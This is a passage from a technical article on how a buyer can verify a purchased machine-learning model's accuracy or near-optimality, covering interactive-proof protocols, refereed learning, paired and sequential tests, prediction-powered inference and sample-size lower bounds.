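Goldwasser and colleagues had already hidden known labels in a protocol where the verifier searches for the best network itself. The prover only labels inputs, so an honest one has little to compute. The verifier needs (4/ε)·ln(2/δ) labelled examples, about 295 in the same case. It can tolerate twice as many wrong labels as Gur and colleagues' verifier because its search finds the exact minimum on the sample, whereas Gur and colleagues set aside ε/4 for a prover whose network is only close to the minimum.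 For a million-weight network, the verifier would have to search through 2^8,000,000 candidates. Goldwasser and colleagues remarked that protocols for delegating computation might relieve the verifier of this search in some cases, and Gur and colleagues' protocol does so for every finite class.

| Protocol, for a million 8-bit weights and ε = δ = 0.05 | Labels the verifier must obtain | Unlabelled inputs | Who searches the class |
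|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues | about 295 | about 18 billion | the verifier |
| Gur and colleagues, labelled sample | about 18 billion | none | the prover |
| Gur and colleagues, hidden labels | about 590 | about 18 billion | the prover |

Two variations by Goldwasser and colleagues reduce the communication. If the inputs follow a known distribution that a computer can generate, the verifier can send a few hundred short random seeds. The prover expands each seed into a long list of inputs, and the verifier knows the label of one input in each list. If a public source of randomness supplies the inputs and the verifier can get labels for inputs it chooses, the prover can publish all its labels once. Any number of verifiers can then each check a few hundred of those labels without contacting the prover. In both variations, the verifier still searches the network class itself.

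### When labels are random

The fixed-label assumption would fail for the shop's orders. Suppose the outcome differs from an honest seller's label in 1% of cases. The seller then matches all 590 hidden labels with probability 0.99^590, about 0.3%, so the verifier almost always rejects an honest seller.

The labelled-sample protocol avoids this problem because its argument relies only on the sample being representative, which holds for random labels too. It therefore also works for the shop, but the verifier has to obtain 18 billion labels instead of 590.

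Bun and colleagues handle random labels with a different protocol, in which the prover knows the whole distribution of inputs and labels. The prover sends a description of the distribution together with the best member of the class. The verifier uses its own examples to test whether every member of the class has nearly the same loss under the description as under the true distribution. If the description passes, the verifier can compare the proposed model with the rest of the class using the description alone.

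This requirement is weaker than matching the whole distribution, which the price-band verifier had to test on its table. It reduces the verifier's sample to the order of √k/ε² for unions of k intervals, and for unions of k separate rectangles in a fixed number of dimensions the sample grows roughly as k^(6/7). But for an arbitrary class of VC dimension d, the general test needs on the order of d/ε² examples, as many as learning does. Bun and colleagues did not try to limit the prover's work, although they suspect that their protocols for intervals and rectangles could be made doubly efficient.

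### Trivial or only expensive

Gur and colleagues do not present their theorem as a solution for neural networks. Their section title refers to the "degeneracy" of PAC verification with unbounded provers, and their abstract says the model "becomes trivial" without double efficiency. The same protocol works for every finite class, so the features that make price bands easier to verify than other classes no longer matter. The prover does the hard part, finding the best member and ruling out the others, and the model places no limit on its computation.

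The theorem has no direct practical use for networks because the honest prover's running time is polynomial in |H|. For networks with 8 million bits of weights, |H| is 2^8,000,000, a number with about 2.4 million digits. Faster computers don't help much, because doubling the prover's speed allows at most one more bit of weights. Even ten 8-bit weights give 2^80 networks, about a trillion trillion.

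The interactive proof inside the protocol is doubly efficient, which can make the whole protocol seem to need less computation than it does. *Towards a Doubly Efficient IP=PSPACE* (2026) defines the term to mean that the prover's running time is polynomial in T, the time that the underlying computation takes, and the verifier's is much less than T. Here the underlying computation is the exhaustive search, so T is at least 2^8,000,000. The same paper reports recent work that extends doubly efficient proofs to more kinds of computation, but in all of them the prover must still do the computation it proves.

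An optimist can reply that limits on the honest prover are optional. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), a paper on using interactive proofs for AI safety, explains that a standard interactive proof restricts only the verifier's running time, and that double efficiency, which also restricts the honest prover's, is an additional requirement. Under the standard definition, an efficient verifier can check near-optimality for every class of finite-precision networks, even though this is a claim about all the networks in the class. The protection against bad networks does not rely on any cryptographic assumption.

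The protocol is also practical for small enough classes, as Gur and colleagues' results for juntas show. Suppose an order record has 100 yes/no facts and the class contains every rule that depends on only three of them. There are 161,700 ways to choose three facts and 256 rules for each choice, which gives about 41 million rules. With ε = δ = 0.05 and one fixed label per record, the buyer needs the same 590 labelled orders and about 70,000 unlabelled ones. The seller has to evaluate about 3 trillion combinations of rule and order, which is feasible on ordinary hardware, though the interactive proof adds to the work. With five facts instead of three, the class would have about 3 × 10^17 rules. Unlike the junta protocol that assumes all records are equally likely, this protocol works for any distribution of orders.

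The design can also use better algorithms, because the interactive proof requires only that the circuit be shallow, regular and correct, not that it try every network. If someone found a shallow circuit with far fewer gates that established the lowest error on a sample for some network class, the honest prover's work would fall with the circuit's size, and the rest of the argument would stay the same.

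If the usual cryptographic assumptions hold, no such improvement can make the honest prover efficient for the class of all polynomial-size circuits. An efficient prover and an efficient verifier would together form an efficient learner for that class, which those assumptions rule out. Particular network architectures might still allow an efficient prover. Until someone finds one, a verifier running the protocol on a million-weight class would reject every real seller, even one who had the best network. The protocol would still be sound, but a verifier can achieve soundness by rejecting everyone.

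## The case for verifying against an algorithm or a rival model

The usual way of training a network doesn't guarantee near-optimality, so a seller probably doesn't know how close its model is to the best in its class. Mutreja and Shafer point out that many algorithms people would like to delegate have no such guarantee but usually reach a loss that is good enough in practice. On this view, the buyer of a network should ask for a model about as good as it would have got by collecting the data and running the training itself, or better than some alternative it could have had, rather than one close to the best in its class.

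### Competing with an algorithm

In Mutreja and Shafer's definition of *PAC verification of an algorithm*, the two parties name a training algorithm A. Completeness and soundness are defined as before, except that the accepted model h must satisfy L(h) ≤ E[L(h_A)] + ε, where h_A is the model that A outputs. The expectation averages over A's randomness, such as the data it draws and its random starting weights. The seller doesn't need to have run A, since any model that meets this bound qualifies.

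Mutreja and Shafer compare h's loss with A's average loss rather than with the loss of one particular run, because the verifier is supposed to use less data than A needs and so can't determine what loss any particular run reached. The average can be a lenient benchmark when training is erratic. If nine runs in ten reach a loss of 0.10 and the tenth fails with a loss of 0.50, the average is 0.14. With ε = 0.02, the buyer might accept a model with a loss of 0.16, which is worse than 90% of runs.

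The benchmark follows A's actual performance on the buyer's distribution, even when A's worst-case guarantee is much weaker. Mutreja and Shafer illustrate this in the 2026 journal version of their paper with a greedy algorithm that looks for a small set of points in a network such that every link touches a chosen point. In the worst case the greedy set is twice as large as necessary, but on some networks it is the smallest possible. They show that on those networks the verifier's answer must also be close to the smallest possible.

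### Algorithms that only ask for averages

Mutreja and Shafer give a protocol for algorithms that learn about the data only through *statistical queries*, which are yes/no questions about a single example, such as "did this order cost more than $50 and get returned?" For each query, the algorithm receives the fraction of examples in D for which the answer is yes, with an error of up to a tolerance τ. It sends queries in batches, using the results so far to choose the next batch, and eventually outputs a model.

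A batch of queries sorts all possible examples into groups. Two examples are in the same group if every query has the same answer for both. The number of groups, s, is the *partition size*. Ten price cutoffs divide the orders into 11 groups, but ten unrelated yes-or-no questions can divide them into 1,024.

The verifier runs A itself and gets the statistics from the prover. For each batch of queries, it works out the groups and asks the prover what fraction of examples falls in each. It then uses an identity test to check its own examples against these fractions, and rejects if the test fails. Otherwise it adds up the fractions to answer the queries and lets A continue.

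A single run could produce a poor model even if A does well on average. The verifier therefore trains 8·ln(4/δ)/ε models with A and keeps the one with the fewest errors on a separate sample. For ε = δ = 0.05, that is 702 training runs.

The identity test needs on the order of √s/τ² examples. Answering a batch without a prover takes on the order of s/τ² examples if the batch contains every possible combination of its groups. For s = 10,000 and τ = 0.05, ignoring constants and logarithms, the verifier needs 40,000 examples instead of 4 million. The honest prover's bound is s³/τ², or 400 trillion examples.

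The proof also makes the benchmark weaker than the definition suggests. A dishonest prover can shift every answer by up to about τ without failing the test, so Mutreja and Shafer use as the benchmark A's average loss when the errors in the answers it receives are nearly as harmful as the tolerance allows. If A is sensitive to small errors, this loss can be much higher than its loss in ordinary use.

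### Gradient descent as a list of averages

Gradient descent trains a network in small steps. At each step it computes, for every weight, how the average loss over D would change if that weight moved slightly, then shifts all the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. These averages can be computed from statistical queries. For example, a separate yes/no query can cover each binary digit of an order's effect on a weight, so with a million weights and eight digits per effect, one step takes 8 million queries.

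The identity test is infeasible here because the partition has too many groups. Two orders are in the same group only if they have the same effect, to eight digits, on all million weights, which will rarely happen unless the orders are identical. If an order record has 100 yes/no facts and a label, there could be close to 2^101 groups, and √s would be about 10^15.

The verifier could instead count the answers in an ordinary sample. If the queries don't depend on the sample, estimating B fractions to within τ takes on the order of log(B)/τ² examples. Mutreja and Shafer's identity test needs fewer only if log(B) is larger than √s, where s is the number of groups. For 8 million queries, log(B) is about 16, so the identity test would be worthwhile only with fewer than about 250 groups.

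However, gradient descent chooses each step's queries based on the answers to the previous ones. If the same sample is used to answer them all, the later queries adapt to chance features of that sample and the estimates become unreliable. The best known methods for answering k adaptive queries need about √k examples, which is close to the minimum possible.

### Certificates that any buyer can check

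*Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms* (Ngo and Kim, 2026) uses the fact that a finished training run is a fixed list of queries. Mutreja and Shafer independently observed this in the journal version of their paper. If A uses no randomness, the scheme works as follows.

1. The seller runs A, records the answer to every query, and publishes the model with the list of answers.
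2. The buyer runs A again, using the published answers instead of its own data, and rejects if the result is not the published model.
3. The buyer estimates all the answers at once from its own sample, to within τ/3, and rejects if any published answer differs from its estimate by more than 2τ/3.

If the buyer accepts, every published answer is within τ of the truth for the buyer's own distribution. The number of samples the buyer needs grows with log k instead of √k, where k is the number of queries. For a million queries, that is about 14 instead of 1,000, before dividing by τ².

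The seller publishes the certificate once, and any number of buyers can check it without contacting the seller. Each check uses the buyer's own orders, so the protection doesn't depend on where the seller got its data. A certificate from a seller that trained only on one December's orders would fail if December's averages differed noticeably from the buyer's.

Suppose the seller trains a million-weight network for 10,000 steps, using 80 billion queries. With τ = 0.01 and a 5% chance of failure, the standard bound requires about 1.3 million labelled orders. Doubling the number of steps adds only about 31,000 orders.

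The method does much worse on computation, because the buyer has to repeat the training. Ngo and Kim aim only to save data, and they don't count the computation needed to evaluate a query. In this example, the buyer would have to compute the effect of all 1.3 million orders on every weight at each of the 10,000 steps, processing 13 billion orders in total. An ordinary training run with 100 orders per step would process one million.

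The tolerance is also a serious problem for a large network. Many training runs limit the length of each example's gradient (its list of effects on the weights) to 1, so the average gradient also has length at most 1. If each of a million entries can be off by 0.01, the total error can have length 0.01 × √1,000,000 = 10. A dishonest seller could stay within the tolerance and still steer the training wherever it wanted. Reducing the total error to 0.1 would require a tolerance of 0.0001, and the buyer would need at least 13 billion labelled orders.

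Training also involves random choices, and the seller can't be allowed to pick its own random numbers, since it could try many and publish the most convenient run. Ngo and Kim generate them from the certificate with a public hash function. This multiplies the bound on a dishonest seller's chance of success by a factor that depends on how often training needs fresh randomness. For a seller who can evaluate the hash function a million times, the factor is about a million if the only random choice is the starting weights. If each of 10,000 steps uses a fresh random batch, the factor has more than 20,000 digits and the bound is useless. An interactive version avoids this because the buyer supplies the random numbers, but the seller then has to take part in every check.

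Even a perfect certificate guarantees only what A is known to achieve. Ngo and Kim show that an accepted model meets any goal that A provably reaches from answers within the tolerance. Training a network by gradient descent comes with no such guarantee, so the certificate then shows only that A could have produced this model from averages close to the buyer's own. If A tends to get stuck in a poor local minimum, a network stuck there passes verification.

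Verifying against the class optimum instead would take a prohibitive number of queries in this framework. Ngo and Kim combine their result with Mutreja and Shafer's lower bound of √d examples and conclude that, for every class of VC dimension d, a verifier who relies on statistical queries with a tolerance of about ε, and reveals them to the prover, needs a number of queries exponential in √d.

### Two provers who check each other

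If two sellers offer competing models, h₀ and h₁, the buyer may only want to know which is better. In *Refereed Learning*, Canetti, Linder and Wagaman (2026) study a verifier who faces two provers and knows that at least one is honest, but not which. The models are opaque, so the verifier can run them but can't learn much from their code. With high probability, the verifier must choose a model whose loss L is at most α·min(L(h₀), L(h₁)) + η. The factor α and the extra loss η limit how much worse than the better model the chosen one can be.

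The motivating case is a researcher comparing two models that predict how proteins interact. Checking a single prediction can require making the proteins and imaging them with an electron microscope, so the researcher wants to do as few experiments as possible.

When α = 1, the verifier draws on the order of 1/η² unlabelled inputs and sends them to both provers. Each prover reports the true label and both models' predictions for every input. If the reports are identical, they are correct, because one of the provers is honest. If they differ, the verifier checks one disputed value and uses the report of the prover who was right about it. The verifier then chooses the model with fewer errors. For η = 0.05, ignoring constants, the provers carry out 400 experiments and the verifier at most one. In the single-prover protocols, the verifier had to hide several hundred known labels to catch lies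 that a rival prover would expose here.

This protocol can't tell two very good models apart. If one is wrong on one input in a million and the other on two in a million, a sample of 400 will almost certainly contain no errors. Canetti and colleagues therefore also study η = 0 and α = 1 + ε, where the verifier has to detect differences relative to the size of the losses. Only the inputs on which the models disagree, the *disagreement set*, matter for this comparison. About 1 + 1/ε² random draws from this set are enough to choose well, but the set may be far too small to find by sampling, and a dishonest prover could offer only the inputs that favor its model.

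*Certifiable sampling* solves this. The inputs in the disagreement set can be listed in a fixed order, with a running total of their probabilities. A random point between zero and the final total then picks out an input in proportion to its probability, so the verifier only needs trustworthy totals. If two provers disagree about a total, they must also disagree about the total for the first or second half of the inputs, and the verifier can keep halving the disputed part. With 50 yes/no facts there are 2⁵⁰ possible inputs, so 50 halvings narrow the dispute to a single input, which the verifier can check.

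When all inputs are equally likely and loss means the probability of a wrong answer, Canetti and colleagues' verifier chooses a model whose loss is at most 1 + ε times that of the better one, and it looks up the correct answer for only one input. With a single prover, it would have to look up almost every input to do as well. For other distributions and many other kinds of loss, the factor is 3 + ε.

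Two lower bounds limit these protocols. First, a verifier needs at least about 1/η samples if it knows the input distribution only from samples, or if it learns the truth only from randomly drawn labelled examples. The shop has only such examples, since it can't look up the outcome of an order nobody placed, so it can't use the η = 0 protocol. Second, a general protocol with η = 0 takes the provers exponential time if they can only run the models. The same holds when they can read the code, assuming that certain standard problems such as 3SAT are exponentially hard. Provers can avoid the exponential time in special cases where they already know something about how the models work.

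The method also relies on one prover being honest. Two sellers who collude can make the buyer choose either model. Canetti and colleagues expect that provers with opposing interests would often be enough, and they point to similar systems already in use in which provers benefit from telling the truth. The method also requires the true label to be a fixed function of the input, and whether an order is returned is not.

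### A baseline the auditor owns

The auditor can also compare the delivered model h, without provers, with a baseline g of its own, such as last year's model or a small network the auditor trained. The auditor runs both on the same fresh orders and counts how often each is right when they disagree. This *paired test* works when labels are random and needs no access to the seller's training.

The number of orders it takes depends mostly on the rate ρ at which the two models disagree. With labels of 0 or 1, exactly one of the models is right on each disagreement. If h has a loss that is lower by Δ, it wins a fraction (1 + Δ/ρ)/2 of the disagreements. Suppose the auditor wants at most a 5% chance of crediting a model that is no better than the baseline, and a 95% chance of detecting a real advantage of Δ. It needs about 10.8·(ρ − Δ²)/Δ² orders. For an advantage of two percentage points, Δ =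 0.02, this gives:

| Disagreement rate | Orders needed | Expected disagreements | Expected wins, delivered model to baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | about 1,070 | 43 | 32 to 11 |
| 10% | about 2,700 | 270 | 162 to 108 |
| 30% | about 8,100 | 2,430 | 1,296 to 1,134 |

If the auditor tested each model on a separate sample, with losses of 20% and 22%, it would need about 9,000 orders for each. The paired test saves the most orders when the models are similar, because orders that both models get right or both get wrong don't affect the result. The auditor can measure ρ without labels, so it can work out in advance how many orders to draw. It then needs labels only for the orders on which the models disagree, which is 270 in the middle row.

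Canetti and colleagues describe a version without provers that chooses between two models. The chosen model's loss is at most 1 + ε times the better one's, plus η. The method counts errors only where the models disagree, and it needs on the order of (1 + 1/ε²)/η inputs. With ε = 0.5 and η = 0.01, that is about 500 inputs, compared with 10,000 for a purely additive guarantee.

A paired test would answer the shop's original question of whether an 80%-accurate model is better than always predicting "kept". It can't show that the model is good by any stricter standard. A seller's model with a loss of 20% easily passes against a baseline with a loss of 30%, even if another network of the same size would reach 2%. The baseline is also likely to be weakest when the buyer has little data, which may be why the buyer is buying a model.

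A seller who only has to beat a known baseline has no reason to do much better. Canetti and colleagues make a similar point about competing provers. If the verifier can't distinguish losses closer than η, neither prover gains anything by reducing its loss below η, but if the verifier can compare losses proportionally, a prover who can reach zero has a reason to do it. Competition under proportional comparison would push sellers toward better networks, but comparing two sellers' models won't reveal when neither is good.

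## The case that only the claimed accuracy can be confirmed

One response to these difficulties is to drop the comparison with other models and rely on the accuracy check alone. The check works the same way for a price rule as for a network with a trillion weights, however the seller trained them. It needs no benchmark, which could be weak or take too much computation. For many buyers the result is enough. If the shop saves money whenever the model's loss is below 25%, it can decide whether to use the model without knowing whether a better one exists.

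### How many examples the check needs

Write L for the network's true loss and L̂ for the fraction of mistakes on n fresh examples. Each example adds 0 or 1 to the count of mistakes, so Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages of independent quantities, gives

P(|L̂ − L| > η) ≤ 2·e^(−2nη²).

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for n gives n = ln(2/δ)/(2η²). For η = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this is about 18,400 examples. Halving η quadruples the number, but cutting δ from 0.05 to 0.001 at η = 0.01 only about doubles it, to 38,000.

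The formula assumes that the seller fixed the network before the buyer drew the sample. Otherwise, the seller could deliver a network that has memorized the sample. If the buyer tests k networks on the same sample, δ has to cover all of them and the formula becomes ln(2k/δ)/(2η²). For 1,000 networks, that is about 53,000 examples.

Hoeffding's inequality gives the same margin of error whatever the true loss is, so it requires more orders than necessary when mistakes are rare. An *exact binomial interval* uses the actual distribution of the number of mistakes. A 95% interval contains every loss that would give at least a 2.5% chance of seeing as many mistakes as observed or more, and at least a 2.5% chance of seeing as many or fewer. The table gives the approximate number of orders the buyer needs for the interval to extend at most one percentage point either side of the observed loss.

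| Observed loss | Orders needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 9,700 |
| 20% | 6,400 |
| 5% | 2,200 |
| 1% | 750 |

If the network gets every order right, 299 orders are enough to show with 95% confidence that its loss is below 1%. A network with a loss of 1% would get all 299 right with probability 0.99^299, just under 5%.

### Stopping early

The buyer doesn't know the loss in advance, so it can't use the table to choose a sample size. If it instead labels orders one at a time and stops when the answer is clear, an ordinary 95% interval isn't valid, because such intervals require a sample size chosen beforehand. A buyer that computes an interval at ten evenly spaced points during the test, and rejects the seller's claim as soon as one excludes it, will reject a true claim about 19% of the time.

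A *sequential test* lets the buyer check the results after every order. Suppose the seller claims a loss of 20% and the buyer wants to rule out 30%. The buyer starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets against the claim. Each mistake multiplies the stake by 0.3/0.2 = 1.5, and each correct prediction multiplies it by 0.7/0.8 = 0.875. If the claim is true, the bet is fair, since 0.2 × 1.5 + 0.8 × 0.875 = 1. A stake that starts at 1 and changes only through fair bets, without borrowing, has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, so the buyer can reject the claim if it does. The same argument with the two losses swapped lets the buyer rule out 30% if the stake falls to 1/20.

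If the true loss is either 20% or 30%, this test ends after a little over 100 orders on average, while a fixed-sample test with the same 5% error rates needs about 200. If the true loss is 25%, the average rises to about 180, and some runs go well past 200. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to shorten language model evaluations, similarly notes that comparing models with close performance may take almost the full benchmark.

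Betting against every possible loss at once gives a *confidence sequence*, a series of intervals, one after each example. With probability 95%, all of them contain the true loss. *CELEUS* (2026) builds such intervals for language models and stops when they are narrow enough. It also uses a rule for choosing informative examples and predictions for the rest, and the combined method needed 54–62% fewer evaluated examples than the baseline methods.

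A benchmark is itself a sample, so even a model's exact score on all N questions can differ from its loss on the distribution. Early stopping doesn't remove this error. *CELEUS* adds a correction for it, which is 1.6 percentage points in each direction when N = 10,000 and the chance of failure is 1%, however many of the questions the buyer evaluates. A seller who controlled the order of the questions could also put the easy ones first. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) lists random order among the conditions for valid stopping, along with questions that come from a well-defined population.

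### Cheap scores and a few careful labels

The shop only has to wait to learn whether an order came back, but many other tasks need a person to judge every example. Suppose the shop also buys a network that answers customers' emails. The network's loss is the share of its replies that are wrong, and a member of staff has to read each reply to judge it.

*Prediction-powered inference* combines a few human judgments with many automatic ones. Suppose a language model reads a large pool of replies and marks 15% of them as wrong. Staff check 500 randomly chosen replies from the pool and find that the model undercounts errors by 4 percentage points, so the estimate is 19%. The better the automatic scores predict the human ones, the fewer human labels are needed. According to *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), the number needed falls by a fraction of roughly R², the share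 of the variation in human labels that the scores explain.

R² can be low even for a strong judge. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with people on 68.34% of comparisons between two chatbots' answers. If people and the model each prefer each side half the time, this agreement implies a correlation of about 0.37 and an R² of about 0.13, which would reduce the number of human labels needed by only 13%.

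*Active testing* instead chooses which examples to label. A second model, the surrogate, predicts where the tested network is likely to be wrong. The buyer samples those examples more often and gives them less weight, so that the estimate stays unbiased. Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, tested versions of Llama 2 with 7 and 70 billion parameters on four text-classification tasks, using at most 400 labels. The error of the estimated loss was 32% lower at the median than with random sampling. A surrogate a tenth the size of the tested model worked well. The method did poorly in one case, which Berrada and colleagues traced to wrong labels in the dataset.

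A buyer who doesn't trust the seller also needs a reliable bound on the error, which active testing is less able to provide. Berrada and colleagues' 95% intervals contained the true value only 88% of the time. Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*, combine the two methods and prove that their intervals are valid, but only in the limit of many labels. They also found that random sampling beat ordinary active testing on two image datasets, probably because the surrogate predicted the mistakes poorly. Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, likewise found that picking questions at random sometimes beat more elaborate rules. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) recommends starting with a simple human sample organized by the automatic scores, and adding corrections only if the improvement justifies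 them.

The automatic judge doesn't have to be trustworthy. As long as its scores are final before the buyer picks the replies to check, the corrected estimate is unbiased, and bad scores only make it less precise. The seller could therefore supply the scores. If the seller also claims that they are exactly right, checking becomes much easier, since one wrong score disproves the claim.

### Letting the seller do most of the evaluations

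*Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) studies this arrangement. In an *interactive proof of proximity*, the verifier only has to reject claims that are far from true. The paper separates the effort of drawing an example from the effort of evaluating it, which means running the model and judging its output. The shop has plenty of emails, but judging a reply takes staff time.

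The parties agree on two distances, ε_c < ε_f. The verifier should accept if the true average is within ε_c of the claim and reject if it is more than ε_f away, and it may do either in between. The difference g = ε_f − ε_c is the *tolerance gap*. For a claimed loss of 20% with ε_c = 0.01 and ε_f = 0.03, the gap is 0.02. The simplest protocol is *spot-checking*:

1. The buyer draws on the order of 1/g² fresh emails and sends them all to the seller.
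2. The seller runs the network on each, judges the reply, and returns the list of results.
3. The buyer rejects if the average on the list is more than ε_c + g/2 from the claim.
4. The buyer evaluates on the order of 1/g randomly chosen emails itself, and rejects if any result differs from the seller's.

The sample is large enough that its true average is almost certainly within g/4 of the network's loss. If the claim is off by more than ε_f, the sample's true average is then more than ε_c + 3g/4 from the claim. To pass step 3, the seller has to shift the average by more than g/4, so more than a fraction g/4 of the results must be false. A few multiples of 1/g random checks will probably find at least one false result.

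Ignoring constants, a gap of 0.02 takes 2,500 fresh emails and 50 evaluations by the buyer. With the constants from Hoeffding's inequality and a total chance of at most 5% of accepting a false claim, it takes about 88,000 emails and 740 evaluations. A buyer working alone needs 18,400 of each for the same gap. The seller's help cuts the buyer's evaluations by a factor of 25 but requires almost five times as many emails. At five minutes per reply, the buyer's staff spend 62 hours instead of more than 1,500. The seller's help wouldn't be useful for returned orders, because the buyer gets those labels without staff work.

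Couteau and colleagues prove that the growth rates can't improve:

- The buyer needs at least on the order of 1/g evaluations. With far fewer, it would probably miss a set of altered results just large enough to make the claim false.
- The two parties together need on the order of 1/g² evaluations, because a buyer without a prover could simulate both sides of the protocol.
- The buyer needs on the order of 1/g² fresh samples of its own when the averages involved are not close to 0 or 1. A dishonest seller can send exactly the messages an honest one would send if the loss were 21% when it is really 25%, and only the buyer's own samples can reveal the difference.

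For the 20% claim discussed above, with error rates of 5%, their lower bound is only about 170 samples, so the exact minimum could be far below 88,000. They also prove that if both parties evaluate only a small share of the possible inputs, some risk of rejecting a true claim is unavoidable. The sample bound does not apply to claims at the edge of the range. If the seller claims a loss of exactly zero, about 150 emails classified without a mistake are enough to rule out a loss above 2% with 95% confidence.

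### Inputs from a shared generator

If both parties can run a program that generates the inputs, the buyer can send a short seed instead of a large sample, much as in Goldwasser and colleagues' version for known input distributions. The seller still performs on the order of 1/g² evaluations, but the buyer generates and evaluates only on the order of 1/g examples. Couteau and colleagues also replace the seller's list of results with a claimed total and a short interactive proof that the total is correct.

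One sample can then serve many buyers. The parties first fix the network, the generator and the criteria, and a later public event, such as a lottery draw, supplies the random numbers. The seller evaluates the network once on the resulting examples, and any number of buyers can check the seller's claims with on the order of 1/g evaluations each. Covering 100 criteria instead of one only about doubles the sample, to 180,000 examples for a gap of 0.02, but the seller must judge each output by each criterion. Every buyer must keep its choice of spot checks secret until the seller has committed to the results.

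The confirmed average is the network's average on generated inputs. If the generator's distribution is within τ of the real one in total variation distance (the largest difference in the probability of any event), the network's average on real inputs is within τ of the confirmed average. The protocol gives no bound on τ, and estimating it may take a lot of real data.

### When the two judges disagree

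Step 4 of spot-checking rejects at the first mismatch. This would be unfair to an honest seller if the seller's and buyer's judges sometimes read the same reply differently. Couteau and colleagues therefore allow the two judges to disagree completely on a fraction ρ of examples and by at most γ on the rest, so their average disagreement is at most κ = ρ + (1 − ρ)γ.

The buyer now counts how often the seller's results differ from its own. For an honest seller, this mismatch rate averages at most κ. A seller with a false claim has to report an average more than g away from its own judges' true average. That true average is within κ of the buyer's, so the mismatch rate is at least g − κ, ignoring sampling error. If κ is less than g/2, the buyer can use a mismatch rate of g/2 as the cutoff.

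The usable gap shrinks from g to g − 2κ. If g = 0.02 and the judges disagree on 0.5% of replies, the usable gap is 0.01, which raises the sample from 2,500 to 10,000 and the buyer's evaluations from 50 to 200, again ignoring constants. If they disagree on 1%, the usable gap is zero and the protocol no longer works. If the seller used GPT-5.2 as the judge and the buyer used people, with the 68% agreement rate above, the protocol could confirm the seller's claims only with a gap above 63 percentage points.

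The protocol confirms the average according to the seller's judges, but it assumes the bound on disagreement, which the buyer has to establish separately.

### Fairness, calibration and harm as averages

Many other properties reduce to shares of examples that meet some yes-or-no condition. Couteau and colleagues work out several such reductions:

| Property | Averages to confirm | What the reduction assumes |
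|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1: wrong predictions | The labels are reliable |
| Harmlessness | 1: outputs that a judge calls harmful | The judging procedure is fixed before the sample is drawn |
| Statistical parity (two groups get positive predictions at the same rate) | 4: the size of each group, and its members with positive predictions | Each record shows the group, and neither group is very rare |
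| Equalized odds (the same, separately for each true label) | 8 | As for statistical parity, plus reliable labels |
| Calibration at one score | 2: examples with that score, and those that also have a positive label | The score is common enough, and the labels are reliable |
| Robustness | 1: predictions that change when the input is altered at random | The random alterations are the ones that matter |

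Calibration means, for example, that 70% of the orders a model gives a 70% chance of return come back. The buyer confirms the share of all orders that get this score and the share that both get it and come back, then checks that the second is 0.7 times the first. The robustness check covers alterations on average, so it doesn't show how the model performs against an attacker who looks for the worst one.

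The reductions need a lot of data for small groups because they divide one share by another. Suppose a group places 1% of orders and the buyer wants to know the group's rate of positive predictions to within 5 percentage points. The buyer must then estimate the share of all orders that both belong to the group and get a positive prediction to within 0.0005, which makes 1/g² 4 million. If the records show who belongs to the group, it takes less data to draw 40,000 orders, keep the 400 or so from the group, and run the protocol on those.

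Using a generator makes the confirmed rate less reliable for small groups. If a group makes up 5% of the generated records, its real rate can differ from the confirmed one by up to 50 percentage points, even when τ = 0.01.

### What an accepted claim implies about the class optimum

Suppose the buyer accepts a claimed loss of 20% with ε_f = 0.03. If the true loss were below 17% or above 23%, the buyer would have accepted with probability at most 5%. If the network belongs to a class H and its loss is between 17% and 23%, then L(H) is at most 23%. The accepted claim gives no lower bound on L(H) above zero.

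A larger sample wouldn't change this. Goldwasser and colleagues pointed out that a loss of 15% can be close to the best possible on one task and far from it on another. Each fresh example has a 15% chance of being a mistake on either task, so for any sample size, the number of mistakes has the same distribution on both. To tell the two cases apart, the buyer would have to look for a pattern in the mistakes, which amounts to searching for a better network.

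Couteau and colleagues distinguish their protocols from PAC verification in the same way, noting that theirs can confirm results far from the best the class can achieve. A seller whose network has a loss of 45% passes by claiming 45%. An accepted claim establishes near-optimality only if the claimed loss plus ε_f is at most the buyer's tolerance ε, and any model with a loss that low is near-optimal whatever the class's best loss is.

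## How much data a verifier needs when the class is a neural network

Checking a network's accuracy to within five percentage points takes about 740 labelled examples, whatever the network's size. Checking that it is near-optimal can take far more, and the number can grow with the richness of the class. Mutreja and Shafer proved that if the protocol has to work on every distribution, the verifier needs at least on the order of √d/ε² labelled examples for any class of VC dimension d. This bound holds no matter how powerful the prover is or how many messages the two parties exchange.

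### Fair coins and slightly biased coins

The proof starts with d inputs that the class can label in every possible way, all equally likely to be drawn. It then compares two cases, which for ε = 0.05 look like this:

- In the first, a fair coin sets the label on every draw, so every function has a loss of 0.5.
- In the second, someone has secretly picked one labelling of the d inputs at random, and the label on each draw matches it with probability 60%. Some member of the class agrees with the secret labelling everywhere, so the class optimum is 0.4.

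Anyone with a working protocol could use it to tell these cases apart. They would run the prover themselves on coin-flip labels they generate, and give the verifier the real data. In the first case this prover is honest, so the verifier has to accept some function, which has a loss of 0.5 like every other function. In the second case the prover is in effect dishonest, so the verifier has to reject or output a function with a loss of at most 0.45. Measuring the output's loss on the order of 1/ε² further examples then shows which case it is.

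Apart from those further examples, the verifier therefore needs at least as many examples as it takes to distinguish the two cases. An input that appears only once doesn't help, because its label is equally likely to be 0 or 1 in both cases, so the evidence has to come from repeated inputs. In the second case, two labels for the same input agree with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, instead of 0.5. Detecting that difference takes roughly 2,500 repeated pairs, and getting that many pairs takes about 71,000 draws if d is a million. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of draws, which is why the bound contains √d. Learning the secret labelling well enough would take on the order of d/ε² draws, or 400 million.

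Extra unlabelled inputs don't help the verifier here, since the inputs follow the same distribution in both cases.

### A network with 25 million weights

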